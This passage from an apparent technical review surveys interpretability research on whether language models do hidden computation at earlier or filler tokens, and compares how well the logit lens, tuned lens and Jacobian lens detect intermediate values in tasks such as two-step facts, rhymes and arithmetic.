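Two-step questions are a natural test because the first step concerns a single word in the prompt. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) found that models work out the intermediate value in their early layers and the final answer in later ones. When they copied a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one, up to 66 per cent of the previously wrong answers became correct. This fits the rule that hidden information can't move to a lower layer, so a model that identifies the state too late has too few layers left to find its capital.

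In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied the Dallas question in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to approximate parts of the model using units called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They also found signs of a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas.

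Zahedi and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-3-4B-it and compared token positions. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, which were 25 of 46 about American cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. In most of its wrong answers, the model gave the intermediate answer, the state or country, instead of its capital. They read each vector with the logit lens and with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which first corrects the vector for the average effect of the layers above. They counted a state as readable if it was among the top five words.

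They then edited the vectors in two ways. A swap replaces the vector's component along the direction for the old state with one along the direction for a new state. A copy replaces the whole vector with the one from a prompt about another city. The table gives the results for the American questions.

| | City token ("Dallas") | Last token ("is") |
|---|---|---|
| State readable with the J-lens | From layer 7 | From layer 23 |
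| State readable with the logit lens | From layer 22 | From layer 25 |
| Swapping the state gives the new state's capital | 92% of pairs | At most 8% of pairs |
| Copying the whole vector changes the answer | Up to layer 24 | From layer 25 |

For the other cities, the swap worked in 98 per cent of pairs at the city token and in at most 22 per cent at the last token. Random edits of the same size never worked. These results are strong evidence that the model stores the state at the city token and uses it from there. Below layer 23, neither lens can read the state at the last token, but the J-lens can read it at the city token from layer 7. To find the state that early, a researcher would need to look at the city token and also use a suitable decoder, because the logit lens cannot read the state there until 15 layers after the J-lens can.

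The failed swaps at the last token are harder to interpret. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that "Texas" is readable there but not used, and that the model computes the capital from the copy at the city token. But on the Dallas question, the swap at the last token made the model answer "California". In the upper layers, the J-lens direction for a word is close to the word's row of the unembedding matrix (cosine 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33), so the swap may just have pushed the model to output the name of the state. That would disrupt the answer whether or not the model was using "Texas" at that position. The copying experiment shows that, from layer 25, the last token holds the information the answer depends on, but not in what form.

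The answer was the next token in all these prompts, so "Austin" had to reach the last position, and on the Dallas question it became readable there at layer 26. But the finding about the city token carries over to reasoning prompts, because a vector depends only on the tokens up to its own position. If two prompts are identical up to the word "Dallas", the vectors at "Dallas" are identical at every layer, whether the rest of the prompt calls for an immediate answer or step-by-step reasoning. The information about Texas will be in the cache in both cases. This experiment did not test whether the model reads it from there when it writes out its reasoning.

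### Working over meaningless tokens

Bharadwaj's small transformer could solve problems while writing dots, but only after special training. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that a commercial model gained nothing from such filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) show in *Reading Between the Dots* that larger, more recent models do benefit from it. They studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion), neither trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing.

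Each prompt consisted of a question, a stretch of filler and the word "Answer:", after which the model had to give the answer immediately. The filler was a row of dots, a count (1 2 3 4 5) or the alphabet. There were four kinds of question:

- **One fact plus a number:** the age at which Mozart died plus 93.
- **Two facts:** the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon.
- **A letter of a name:** the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
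- **A system of equations:** nonsense variables defined in terms of one another, with a question about one of them.

| Task | Model | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
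| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 (easier version) | 18% | 36% |

Scrambled filler helped less, and filler before the question didn't help at all. We would expect the second result if the models work on the question at the filler positions, because tokens before the question can't contain information about it. However, a Qwen 3 model with 480 billion parameters improved slightly on the letter task and not on addition.

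Brauer and colleagues then applied the plain logit lens at every layer and filler position, and looked at the highest-ranked number. On the two-fact task in DeepSeek V3, the first atomic number was easiest to read at the start of the filler, the second further along, and the sum only in the last layers just before the answer. For questions that the model answered correctly with ten dots, the best single cells were these:

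| Value | Best position | Layer | Top number matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The label "Filler:", before the first dot | 50 | 79% |
| Second atomic number | One of the dots | 51 | 58% |
| Sum | Just before the answer | 59 | 89% |

The J-lens had the same three best cells as the plain lens, with accuracies within two percentage points, so the plain lens was good enough in this case when applied at the right positions. To search without knowing in advance which cell to check, the researchers subtracted the average over all examples from the lens's scores, then added up the results over all the filler positions in the upper half of the layers. On the systems of equations, the value of the variable in question was among the top two numbers 82 per cent of the time. On the two-fact task, both atomic numbers were in the top two for 35 per cent of examples in DeepSeek V3 and 74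 per cent in Kimi K2.

A zero at the end of the prompt can be misleading, as the questions that the models got wrong show. The correct sum was almost absent in these cases, but the two atomic numbers were still readable at the filler positions. In DeepSeek V3, they were the top two numbers in 55 per cent of the wrong examples, compared with 34 per cent of the right ones, where the sum could take one of the top two places. In the wrong examples, the model had retrieved both atomic numbers but failed to add them. A researcher who looked only for the correct sum at the last token would have found nothing and might have concluded that the model had not started the computation.

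These readings alone don't show that the model used the information at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues tested this by transplanting parts of the KV cache. They took 500 pairs of one-fact questions with the same added number but different facts. In each pair, they replaced the keys and values at one prompt's filler positions with those from the other prompt, the donor. They left the rest of the first prompt unchanged, including the question. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of pairs.

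The same test on 409 pairs of equation systems raised the donor's answer from 236th to 15th in rank. The model's answer changed 35 per cent of the time but matched the donor's only 6 per cent of the time. So the filler affects the answer but doesn't fully determine it. One likely reason is that the original question is still in the cache, where the answer position can read it directly.

A third transplant tested whether the lens had identified the right positions. The two-fact task with 50 dots had 53 filler positions, and the first atomic number was readable at 12 of them. The researchers used pairs of questions that differed only in this number.

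| Positions replaced | Rise in the rank of the donor's answer |
|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 places |
| The 12 where the lens read the number | 65 places |
| The other 41 | 12 places |

In this task, a zero lens reading at a filler position was a fairly good sign that the position contributed little. The 12 places gained from the other 41 positions suggest that the lens missed some of the information, or that some of it was too weak to pass the researchers' threshold.

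All these prompts required an immediate answer, so they don't show that a model works the same way when it can write out its reasoning. A comparison by Brauer and colleagues suggests it may not. They gave DeepSeek V3 systems of equations to solve with no filler, with 25 dots and with written steps, using 500 examples of each. The intermediate values were spread across the dots, but when the model wrote out its steps, each value became readable directly before the model wrote it. A model that can write its steps may therefore not compute each value until it is about to write it, and a zero at the prompt's end would then be accurate. The researchers point out that the comparison is visual and uses a single task. It also covers only what the logit lens can read.

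### Rhymes

In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line depends on a word many tokens earlier. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it", and the model finished its second line with "rabbit". On the newline token between the two lines, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probabilities for the final word changed only if they made the edit at the newline. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

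The newline was the last token of the prompt, and the next token was "His". The vectors at the prompt's end therefore contained a word that the model would write later, so a search there can succeed even when the answer doesn't come next. Lindsey and colleagues used their trained features rather than the logit lens, so the result doesn't show whether the lens would have found "rabbit". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features missed some plans.

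Other models mostly don't use the newline in this way. Ma and Rui took pairs of prompts whose first lines end in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced the vectors at one position, in all layers at once, with those from the other prompt, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with that prompt's word.

| Model | Replaced at the first line's last word | Replaced at the newline |
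|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Each figure comes from 100 completions of only five pairs of prompts. The prompts continue for a few words into the second line ("and hoped that"), so they don't end at the newline. But replacing the vectors at positions after the newline never produced the other rhyme in any model. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the information that decides the rhyme therefore goes from the earlier word to the later one without passing through the tokens at the end of the prompt, which is direct evidence that earlier computation doesn't have to pass through the last token to affect later output.

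This route is weaker evidence of hidden computation, because it may carry only the sound of the word "fright", which is in the prompt. The model could choose its rhyme when it reaches the end of the line. If so, a zero for "night" at the end of the prompt would correctly indicate that the model had not yet chosen. Linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the newline in the three largest models, but in two of them replacing the newline made almost no difference.

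Gemma-3-27B is the exception. Its rhyme depends on the first line's last word up to about layer 30, and on the newline after that. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They also cite *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), which used a different kind of edit and found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters keep the relevant information at the last word. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* defines planning more strictly, requiring that the planned word also influence the words that lead up to it. By that standard, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

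### Arithmetic at the last token

The best evidence against computation at earlier tokens comes from mental arithmetic. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how much of a model they could disable before it stopped solving problems such as 42 + 20 − 15. Their main model was Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and represents each number in these problems as a single token. They imposed three restrictions:

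1. In the first 15 layers, no token has any information about the specific numbers elsewhere in the problem. The researchers achieved this by replacing each token's vector with its average over many problems that have the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere.
2. In the next two layers, the last token can read all the others, but the others can read only themselves and the marker at the start of the text.
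3. In the remaining layers, the last token can also read only itself and that marker.

Under these restrictions, no earlier token can contain the sum of the first two numbers, because none has access to both. The restricted model still solved 99.5 per cent of the three-number additions that the full model could solve, so the last token doesn't need partial sums from other positions. Removing the last token's access to the other tokens in layer 15 alone caused a large drop in accuracy on every task, which confirms that the full model relies on this transfer too.

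For problems like these, the last token is the right place to look, as long as the answer comes next. The layer also matters, because the last token has all the necessary information after layer 16, but the correct answer appears clearly among the lens's top three tokens only from about layer 24.

This result shows that work at other tokens is unnecessary for these problems, but it doesn't rule out that the full model does some. The result also depends on the prompt's format. With "The sum of A and B is", the restricted model solved everything that the full model could. With a word problem about John's and Jane's cookies, or a short Python program, it solved 2 per cent or less, although the full model was right more than 99 per cent of the time. On A − B + C, Llama-3-8B kept only 31 per cent of its correct answers under the restrictions, while Llama-3.1-8B kept 97 per cent. Two older models,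 Pythia and GPT-J, kept 44 to 79 per cent of theirs on problems with two numbers.

Mamidanna and colleagues note that their findings contradict those of Biran and colleagues, who found that models work out the intermediate value first and then pass it on. They suggest that training to predict the next token leaves a model little capacity for intermediate results that it will need only later. The findings may also differ because the tasks differ. The fact that Dallas is in Texas is useful in almost any text about Dallas, and a model needs only the word "Dallas" to retrieve it. The sum of 42 and 20 is useful only if the rest of the problem calls for it, which it doesn't if the next symbol is a multiplication sign. It would then make sense for a model to retrieve facts early and leave arithmetic until it has processed the whole problem.

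DeepSeek V3's behaviour on the systems of equations is consistent with this. Without filler, the intermediate values and the answer all appeared at the answer position, as the arithmetic results would suggest. With 25 dots after the question, the intermediate values appeared at the dots. Where the model did the work therefore depended on whether any tokens came between the question and the answer. Prompts for reasoning models usually have such tokens, because an instruction to think step by step often follows the question and the markers that open the model's turn come after that. None of these studies tested whether models use those tokens as they use dots, but a search for hidden work should include them and the words that name the people, places and quantities in the question.

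## Can useful computation leave no answer to find?

The logit lens can miss an answer that is in a form W_U does not read, or one that is at another token. But a model can also do useful work on a question before it has the answer in any form. Suppose a prompt asks for (36 + 59) × 2, which is 190. A researcher who sees a zero for "190" may take it as evidence against three different claims:

- The model has represented the answer, 190.
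- The model has represented an intermediate value, 95.
- The model has done some work that makes 190 easier to reach, such as establishing that the sum in brackets ends in 5.

A search for "190" directly tests only whether the model has represented the answer. Testing for the intermediate value requires searching for "95". A model can also do partial work, such as determining that the sum ends in 5, without reaching either number. Partial work is harder to find because no token means "the sum ends in 5", so there is no obvious row of W_U to look up.

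### Two paths to 95

In 2025, the Anthropic researchers who studied the Dallas question and the rhymes also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other determines the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, like an entry in an addition table, activates features for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine near the output to give 95.

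Neither path contains the answer. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, the size estimate leaves ten possible sums, and a last digit of 5 leaves one number in every ten, so only 95 fits both. The researchers report that almost none of the addition features they found represent the full solution before the very last layers.

They tested this account by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, keeping the tens digit and giving the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the inputs left the last-digit path largely unaffected. One result did not fit exactly. Suppressing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, but by the same logic it should have been 92. The features also come from a second network that only approximates Haiku.

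In this problem, the next token was 95, so the model had to combine the paths before writing anything. A related example suggests that how a model uses a partial result depends on the context. In the prompt "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 pushed Haiku towards writing "9", but they also activated features that led to 27 because other features indicated that a multiplication was still to come. If the next token is "Let's", a model might have the approximate size and the last digit of a sum at the end of the prompt without combining them there. The researchers did not test this.

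### Weak contributions that add up

Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a model can also build an answer from many small contributions. Suppose a model has to complete "36 + 59 =". Its vocabulary contains the numbers from 0 to 199, which all start with a logit of 0, and 100 common words with a logit of 16. Four components then each add 5 to the logit of every number that fits a simple rule.

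| Rules applied so far | Numbers that fit them all | Logit of "95" | Words ranked above "95" | Probability of "95" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 100 | 0.000000001 |
| From 80 to 99 | 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.0000002 |
| Also from 90 to 119 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.00002 |
| Also a multiple of 5 | 2 | 15 | 100 | 0.004 |
| Also odd | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0.35 |

Any one of these rules alone would leave "95" ranked below all 100 words and tied with between 19 and 99 other numbers. After three rules, the model has eliminated 198 of the 200 numbers, but the probability of "95" still looks like zero on a plot. The fourth rule adds no more than the others did, but it moves "95" into first place.

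A researcher who compared only number tokens would see the progress sooner, because "95" is among the highest-scoring numbers from the first rule on. This works only if the components write along the number tokens' rows of W_U rather than in a misaligned encoding.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports a similar pattern in how models recall facts, and calls it the "additive motif". Several mechanisms contribute to the correct answer, but none is enough on its own.

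In arithmetic, a model can take its first useful step many layers before the result is readable with the lens. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied the lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model, at the end of prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". Number tokens began to gain probability at about layer 9. At layer 28, the numbers decoded after the attention step were roughly the right size. The correct result emerged only around layers 35 to 40. They also replaced the attention output at single layers with the output from a prompt with a minus sign instead of a plus. At layer 14, this lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30 per cent, about 20 layers before that sum was readable with the lens.

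### A bag of heuristics

The rules in the table resemble those that *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found in four open-weight models. The paper examines neurons, the units that make up the part of each layer after attention. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the running total, scaled by how active the neuron is. For the problem "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama-3-8B is highly active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

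Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, in the upper 16 layers, were enough for the model to solve most of the problems. They could match 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules, which they call heuristics. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy didn't fall further because each problem draws on several heuristics. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

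A search for the answer would miss some of these neurons, because those that respond to only one of the two numbers often write information for later layers to use, not logits for possible results. The model's mistakes also fit the additive picture. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly weaker. A model can therefore do much of the correct computation without ranking the correct answer first.

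Later work has found more order among these rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models add by manipulating helical representations of numbers. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced much of the addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Removing them lowered accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Rules such as "odd" and "ends in 5" may therefore be parts of one systematic method, at least for addition.

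Goodfire, the interpretability company where some of these researchers work, uses 6 + 8 as an example in its explanation *a geometric calculator*. Dividing 6 and 8 by 5 leaves remainders of 1 and 3, which add up to 4. Dividing the sum by 10 also leaves 4. The numbers 4, 14, 24 and so on fit both results, and the remainders for 20 and 50 eliminate every candidate below 100 except 14. No single group of neurons has to contain the whole answer, except perhaps the group for 100.

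Feucht and colleagues found that the model uses the same neurons for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It first adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and only later converts 14 into February. To show this, they took the part of the last token's vector that carries the result and inserted it into ordinary addition prompts. When that part came from the August question, the model wrote 14 (or sometimes 114, which leaves the same remainders). Inserting it never raised the probability of a month.

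So by layer 18 the model had done a large part of the work, and the part of the vector that carried the result encoded a number rather than "February". Even a researcher looking for intermediate values might not have tried "14". The model had often done this work even when its final answer was wrong. On month questions that it failed, such as "twenty months after October", the transplant produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. The evidence covers one model and one kind of question, and it comes from patching, so we can't tell from it whether the logit lens would have shown "14".

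### Looking for the intermediate value

In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) searched directly for intermediate values, first with the logit lens and then with a linear probe. They gave Llama-3.2-3B problems with three single-digit numbers and two operations, such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", where the model should multiply first. Some problems had brackets. They kept the 4,401 of the 8,547 problems that the model answered correctly.

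The lens found the intermediate value (9 in the example) in 2,799 of these, or 63.6 per cent, at layers 16 to 27. The paper is inconsistent about what counted as a find, because its description of the method accepts any of the top ten tokens but its results refer only to the top token. If the top ten counted, some of the finds could be coincidences, since the intermediate values are mostly small, common numbers. In either case, the lens missed the intermediate value in 1,602 problems that the model solved.

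The probe predicted the intermediate value with a high R² after layer 0, the first layer. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues take this to mean that the model encodes the value from then on, long before the lens can read it. A simpler explanation is that the probe did much of the arithmetic, since a linear probe can add numbers. It can't compute a product exactly, but for two independent digits from 1 to 9, the best linear formula explains 88 per cent of the variation in their product. The probe would also need information about which two numbers to combine, and the vectors may supply some of it. Without a comparison against a regression on the digits themselves, the high R² at layer 0 is weak evidence that the model had calculated anything there.

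The study therefore leaves the 1,602 misses unexplained. The model may have encoded the intermediate value in a form misaligned with the logit lens, or stored it at another token. It may also have reached the answer by a route like the two paths to 95, where no single state represents the intermediate value.

### Work that has no single-word name

A model may also have chosen a method before it calculates anything. In the precedence study, a second probe used the vectors for "+" and "*" to classify each operation as the first or second to carry out. It was right every time. But a model reads from left to right, so its vector for "*" is the same in "2*3+4" and "2*(3+4)", unless the tokenizer merges the asterisk with the bracket. A probe can't classify that vector correctly in both problems. The perfect score therefore suggests that the test problems left out such pairs or that the tokens revealed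 the order. In both of the paper's example problems, the operation to carry out first is also written first.

An intervention gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers swapped selected coordinates between the vectors for the two operators to see whether the model would switch to working from left to right. For "3 + 4 * 5", working from left to right would change the answer from 23 to 35. An answer of 35 would suggest a change in the order of operations, because swapping the operators themselves would give 3 * 4 + 5, which is 17. The intervention changed the model's top answer in "multiple instances", but the paper gives no success rate. The researchers also chose the coordinates by how much each one raised the logit of the left-to-right answer, so some successes were likely even if the coordinates do not encode the order.

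What a model computes about the question can also matter. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar to Haiku, and when users asked which sport he plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. The Anthropic researchers found features for unfamiliar names that support such a reply, and features for familiar topics that suppress it. When they activated the features for familiar topics, the model named a sport, apparently at random. Whether the model recognises the name determines whether it gives an answer, but a search for the names of sports would not detect that recognition.

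Useful computation can also consist of narrowing down the options. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. Its answer was visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, which the prompt doesn't mention, were active, along with weaker features for bile-duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile-duct disorders. Haiku had narrowed the case down to a few diagnoses, and a search for "visual" would have missed this. In a multiple-choice question, ruling out two of four options doubles the chance of a correct guess, even if the model doesn't yet favour either of the other two.

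### Which work counts?

If all of this counts as work on the answer, the category may become too broad to be useful. To process any prompt, a model has to identify the language and work out which words belong together, and both make the answer easier to reach. On the broadest definition, every forward pass (one run of the text through all the layers) would include work on the answer, and no experiment could show that a model had not begun to work on a question.

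A better criterion is that an internal state counts as useful computation only if it saves the model later work or if altering it changes the answer. To test for saved work, researchers can remove the state and measure whether the model needs a longer chain of thought or makes more mistakes within a fixed number of tokens. To test whether the state affects the answer, they can replace it with the corresponding state from another question.

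The replacement should produce a specific, predicted answer, because general damage also changes answers. When Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues removed the attention output of layer 0, the model got 95.7 per cent of the problems wrong, but this doesn't show that layer 0 does the arithmetic. The transplant from the August question is much better evidence, because it produced a specific answer, 14. The state should also contain something that the prompt doesn't already provide. Otherwise a copy of the plus sign would count, since changing it at layer 14 of GPT-NeoX-20B affected the answer.

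A state can be readable without meeting the criterion for useful computation. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) used a linear probe to look for remainders of sums in a model's internal vectors. Their representation improved with training, but accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than the model had trained on. The high R² at layer 0 in the precedence study doesn't meet the criterion either. Haiku's last-digit path does, because suppressing part of it changed the answer from 95 to 98.

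Identifying a prompt's language doesn't count as work on the content of the answer. The Anthropic researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" and changed the features that represent the prompt's language. Haiku still gave the right word, but in the new language.

The criterion needs to include saved work because models often have more than one way to reach an answer. Nikankin and colleagues' models still solved most of the problems a heuristic applied to after losing that heuristic. If a researcher removes a hidden intermediate value from a reasoning model, the model may also recalculate it in writing and reach the same answer. A longer chain of thought might then be the only sign that the hidden value was useful.

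## Do other decoders find what the logit lens misses?

The final vector at a position is the vector at an intermediate layer plus everything that the later layers add to it:

h_final = h(l) + (sum of the outputs of all later layers)

The logit lens treats the sum in brackets as zero, so it can miss a misaligned answer that the later layers would have converted into a form W_U can decode. Other decoders estimate that sum or replace the single matrix with a more powerful reader. A decoder that does more to the vector can find answers stored in more ways, but it is also more likely to work out an answer that the model had not reached.

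### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, identified two systematic faults in the logit lens. One is bias. They averaged each token's probability on the lens over a large body of text and compared it with the model's own average for that token. To measure the difference between the model's averages p and the lens's averages q, they used the KL divergence:

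KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log₂( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over all tokens v

The difference between the logit lens's average predictions and the model's was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, where zero would mean they were identical. The lens therefore gave tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by the model's probability for each token. By comparison, the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differed by 0.0068 bits. A near-zero reading for an answer may therefore partly reflect a low reading that the lens gives that token on every prompt.

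The other fault comes from drift, the gradual change from layer to layer in how a model represents information. Because of it, an output matrix suited to the last layer decodes earlier layers inaccurately. A few coordinates also have far larger variance than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two of these appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the layers above. When one coordinate is huge, normalisation shrinks all the others, so they contribute less to the lens's output.

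The tuned lens corrects both faults with a learned matrix A_l and a learned constant vector b_l for each layer:

tuned(l, h) = softmax( W_U · norm( A_l · h + b_l ) )

The constant represents what the later layers add on average, and the matrix converts one layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and adjusted A_l and b_l to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's. This took 250 training steps, or about 66 million tokens. Because the target was the model's own output and not the correct answer, training did not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacked. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, this lens was much less biased than the logit lens and closer to the final output.

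This training objective is poorly suited to finding hidden answers. If the next token after a reasoning prompt is "Let's", an ideal tuned lens puts nearly all its probability on "Let's" and almost none on the answer, whether or not the vector contains the answer.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this weakness when they compared three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of their six kinds of prompt required a known intermediate value that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. On the two kinds where the next token was just a full stop or a newline, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the intermediate values.

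The tuned lens can also give an answer too early. On one prompt, the model had to get from "Mars" to "red". With the layers renumbered from 0 to 100, the top readings were these:

| Lens | Top readings, from lower to higher layers |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onwards |

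"Mars" appeared on the tuned lens in some layers, but at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens detects what kind of word is coming and then gives the most likely word of that kind. If so, "red" at layer 38 is not evidence that the model had identified the colour by then. In the lowest third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant b_l, which is the same for every prompt.

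### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to measure what a vector tends to make the model write, now or later. They constructed it as follows:

1. For a vector at layer l and position t, they calculated how a tiny change in each of its coordinates would change the final-layer vector at position t and at every later position. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian.
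2. They averaged the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. This gave one matrix, J_l, for each layer.
3. To read a vector h, they multiplied it by J_l and then applied the model's usual final steps.

lens(l, h) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_l · h ) )

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. For a word whose row in W_U is u, the J-lens measures h along the direction J_lᵀu, because the score u · (J_l h) equals (J_lᵀu) · h. The J-lens needs no training, and averaging over as few as ten passages was enough for it to outperform the other two lenses.

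In the three-dimensional example, the model stored "Paris" as a 5 on axis 3, and a later layer copied it to axis 1 only if the answer was the next token. If this happens in a fifth of the passages, the average Jacobian has a 0.2 in the entry from axis 3 to axis 1, and the J-lens turns the vector (0, 2, 5) into (1, 2, 5). The averaging therefore gives "Paris" a logit of 1 instead of 0, even on a prompt where the copying layer does nothing. But if the layer added axis 3 to axis 1 in half of the passages and subtracted it in the other half, the two effects would cancel and the J-lens would also give "Paris" a logit of 0.

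On all six kinds of prompt, the J-lens ranked the known intermediate values higher than the other lenses did. Its advantage over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and associations, and large for translation, order of operations, poems and spelling mistakes. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the values appeared in the order of the calculation in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5. At the last token, 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed about eight layers later (on the same 100-layer scale), and 49 appeared only in the final layers.

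In another test, the model copied a sentence about a painting after being told to work out 3² − 2 in its head. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", where the next token was "edly", the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The logit lens also showed both numbers on this kind of prompt. So either lens can show an answer that is not the next token, although this case is easy because the prompt explicitly told the model to think about the calculation.

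How much the J-lens helps depends on the layer. In about the lowest third of Sonnet 4.5, none of the lenses gave meaningful readings. The J-lens began to show intermediate values between layers 38 and 58, and the logit lens began to show them from about layer 62. In the last few layers, all three lenses converged on the next token. A researcher who has the logit lens for every layer may therefore gain little from the J-lens, as in Brauer and colleagues' work on filler tokens.

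### Numbers and words that the J-lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues also found a case where the model used a number that the J-lens did not show. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with lines of a fixed width and had it continue each one. The model had to keep track of line length to break its lines in the right place, and it did this correctly on nearly every trial. Yet number tokens almost never reached the J-lens's top three. When the researchers asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared in the J-lens readings at many positions in the prompt.

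They then edited the vectors along the J-lens directions for numbers, replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. In one passage, the model's answer to the question changed from 46 to 65, but the edit had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The J-lens could therefore neither read nor change the length information that controlled the line breaks. That information may not have been a number, since a model could instead track how close it is to the edge. Gurnee and colleagues propose that well-practised, automatic computations bypass the representations that the J-lens shows. They cannot predict which computations will do so, so a zero on an untested task is hard to interpret.

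They name several other limits. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and it lists words without the relations between them. Some of its readings make no sense to people. The lack of readings in the lower layers could mean either that those layers contain nothing a model could put into words or that the average Jacobian fails so far from the output.

Zahedi and colleagues found a more specific problem caused by averaging in Gemma-3-4B-it. They gave the model five worked examples of a task, such as naming a word's opposite, followed by a new word. At the new word's position, they tried the same two kinds of edit as on the Dallas question, a J-lens swap and a replacement of the whole vector. The table gives the success rates at the best layer.

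| Task | J-lens swap | Whole vector replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 95% |
| Word to its opposite | 0% | 80% |
| English word to French | 1% | 88% |

Swaps along the logit lens's directions did no better than 7 per cent on the last two tasks. The information was certainly present in this experiment, because the model could not answer "due" unless the vector at the token "undue" represented "undue" in some form. The J-lens ranked a country first or second at its own token from layer 1 onwards, but it ranked the words in the last two tasks only about 200th at layer 4.

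Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to words having several meanings. A name has much the same effect in every context, so averaging over contexts preserves it. The effects of a word like "flat", which has 24 senses in the WordNet dictionary, vary with context and partly cancel when averaged. Words with more senses did rank worse, with correlations of 0.45 for the first of these tasks and 0.71 for the second. Common words tend to have more senses, so frequency may explain part of the pattern.

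A rank of 200th is still high in Gemma 3's vocabulary of more than 260,000 tokens. A researcher who looked only at the top five tokens would have missed these words, but one who compared their ranks with those of unrelated words might have found them. This result matters because many hidden answers, such as "right", "left" or "light", are ordinary words with several senses.

### A model's own last layers as a decoder

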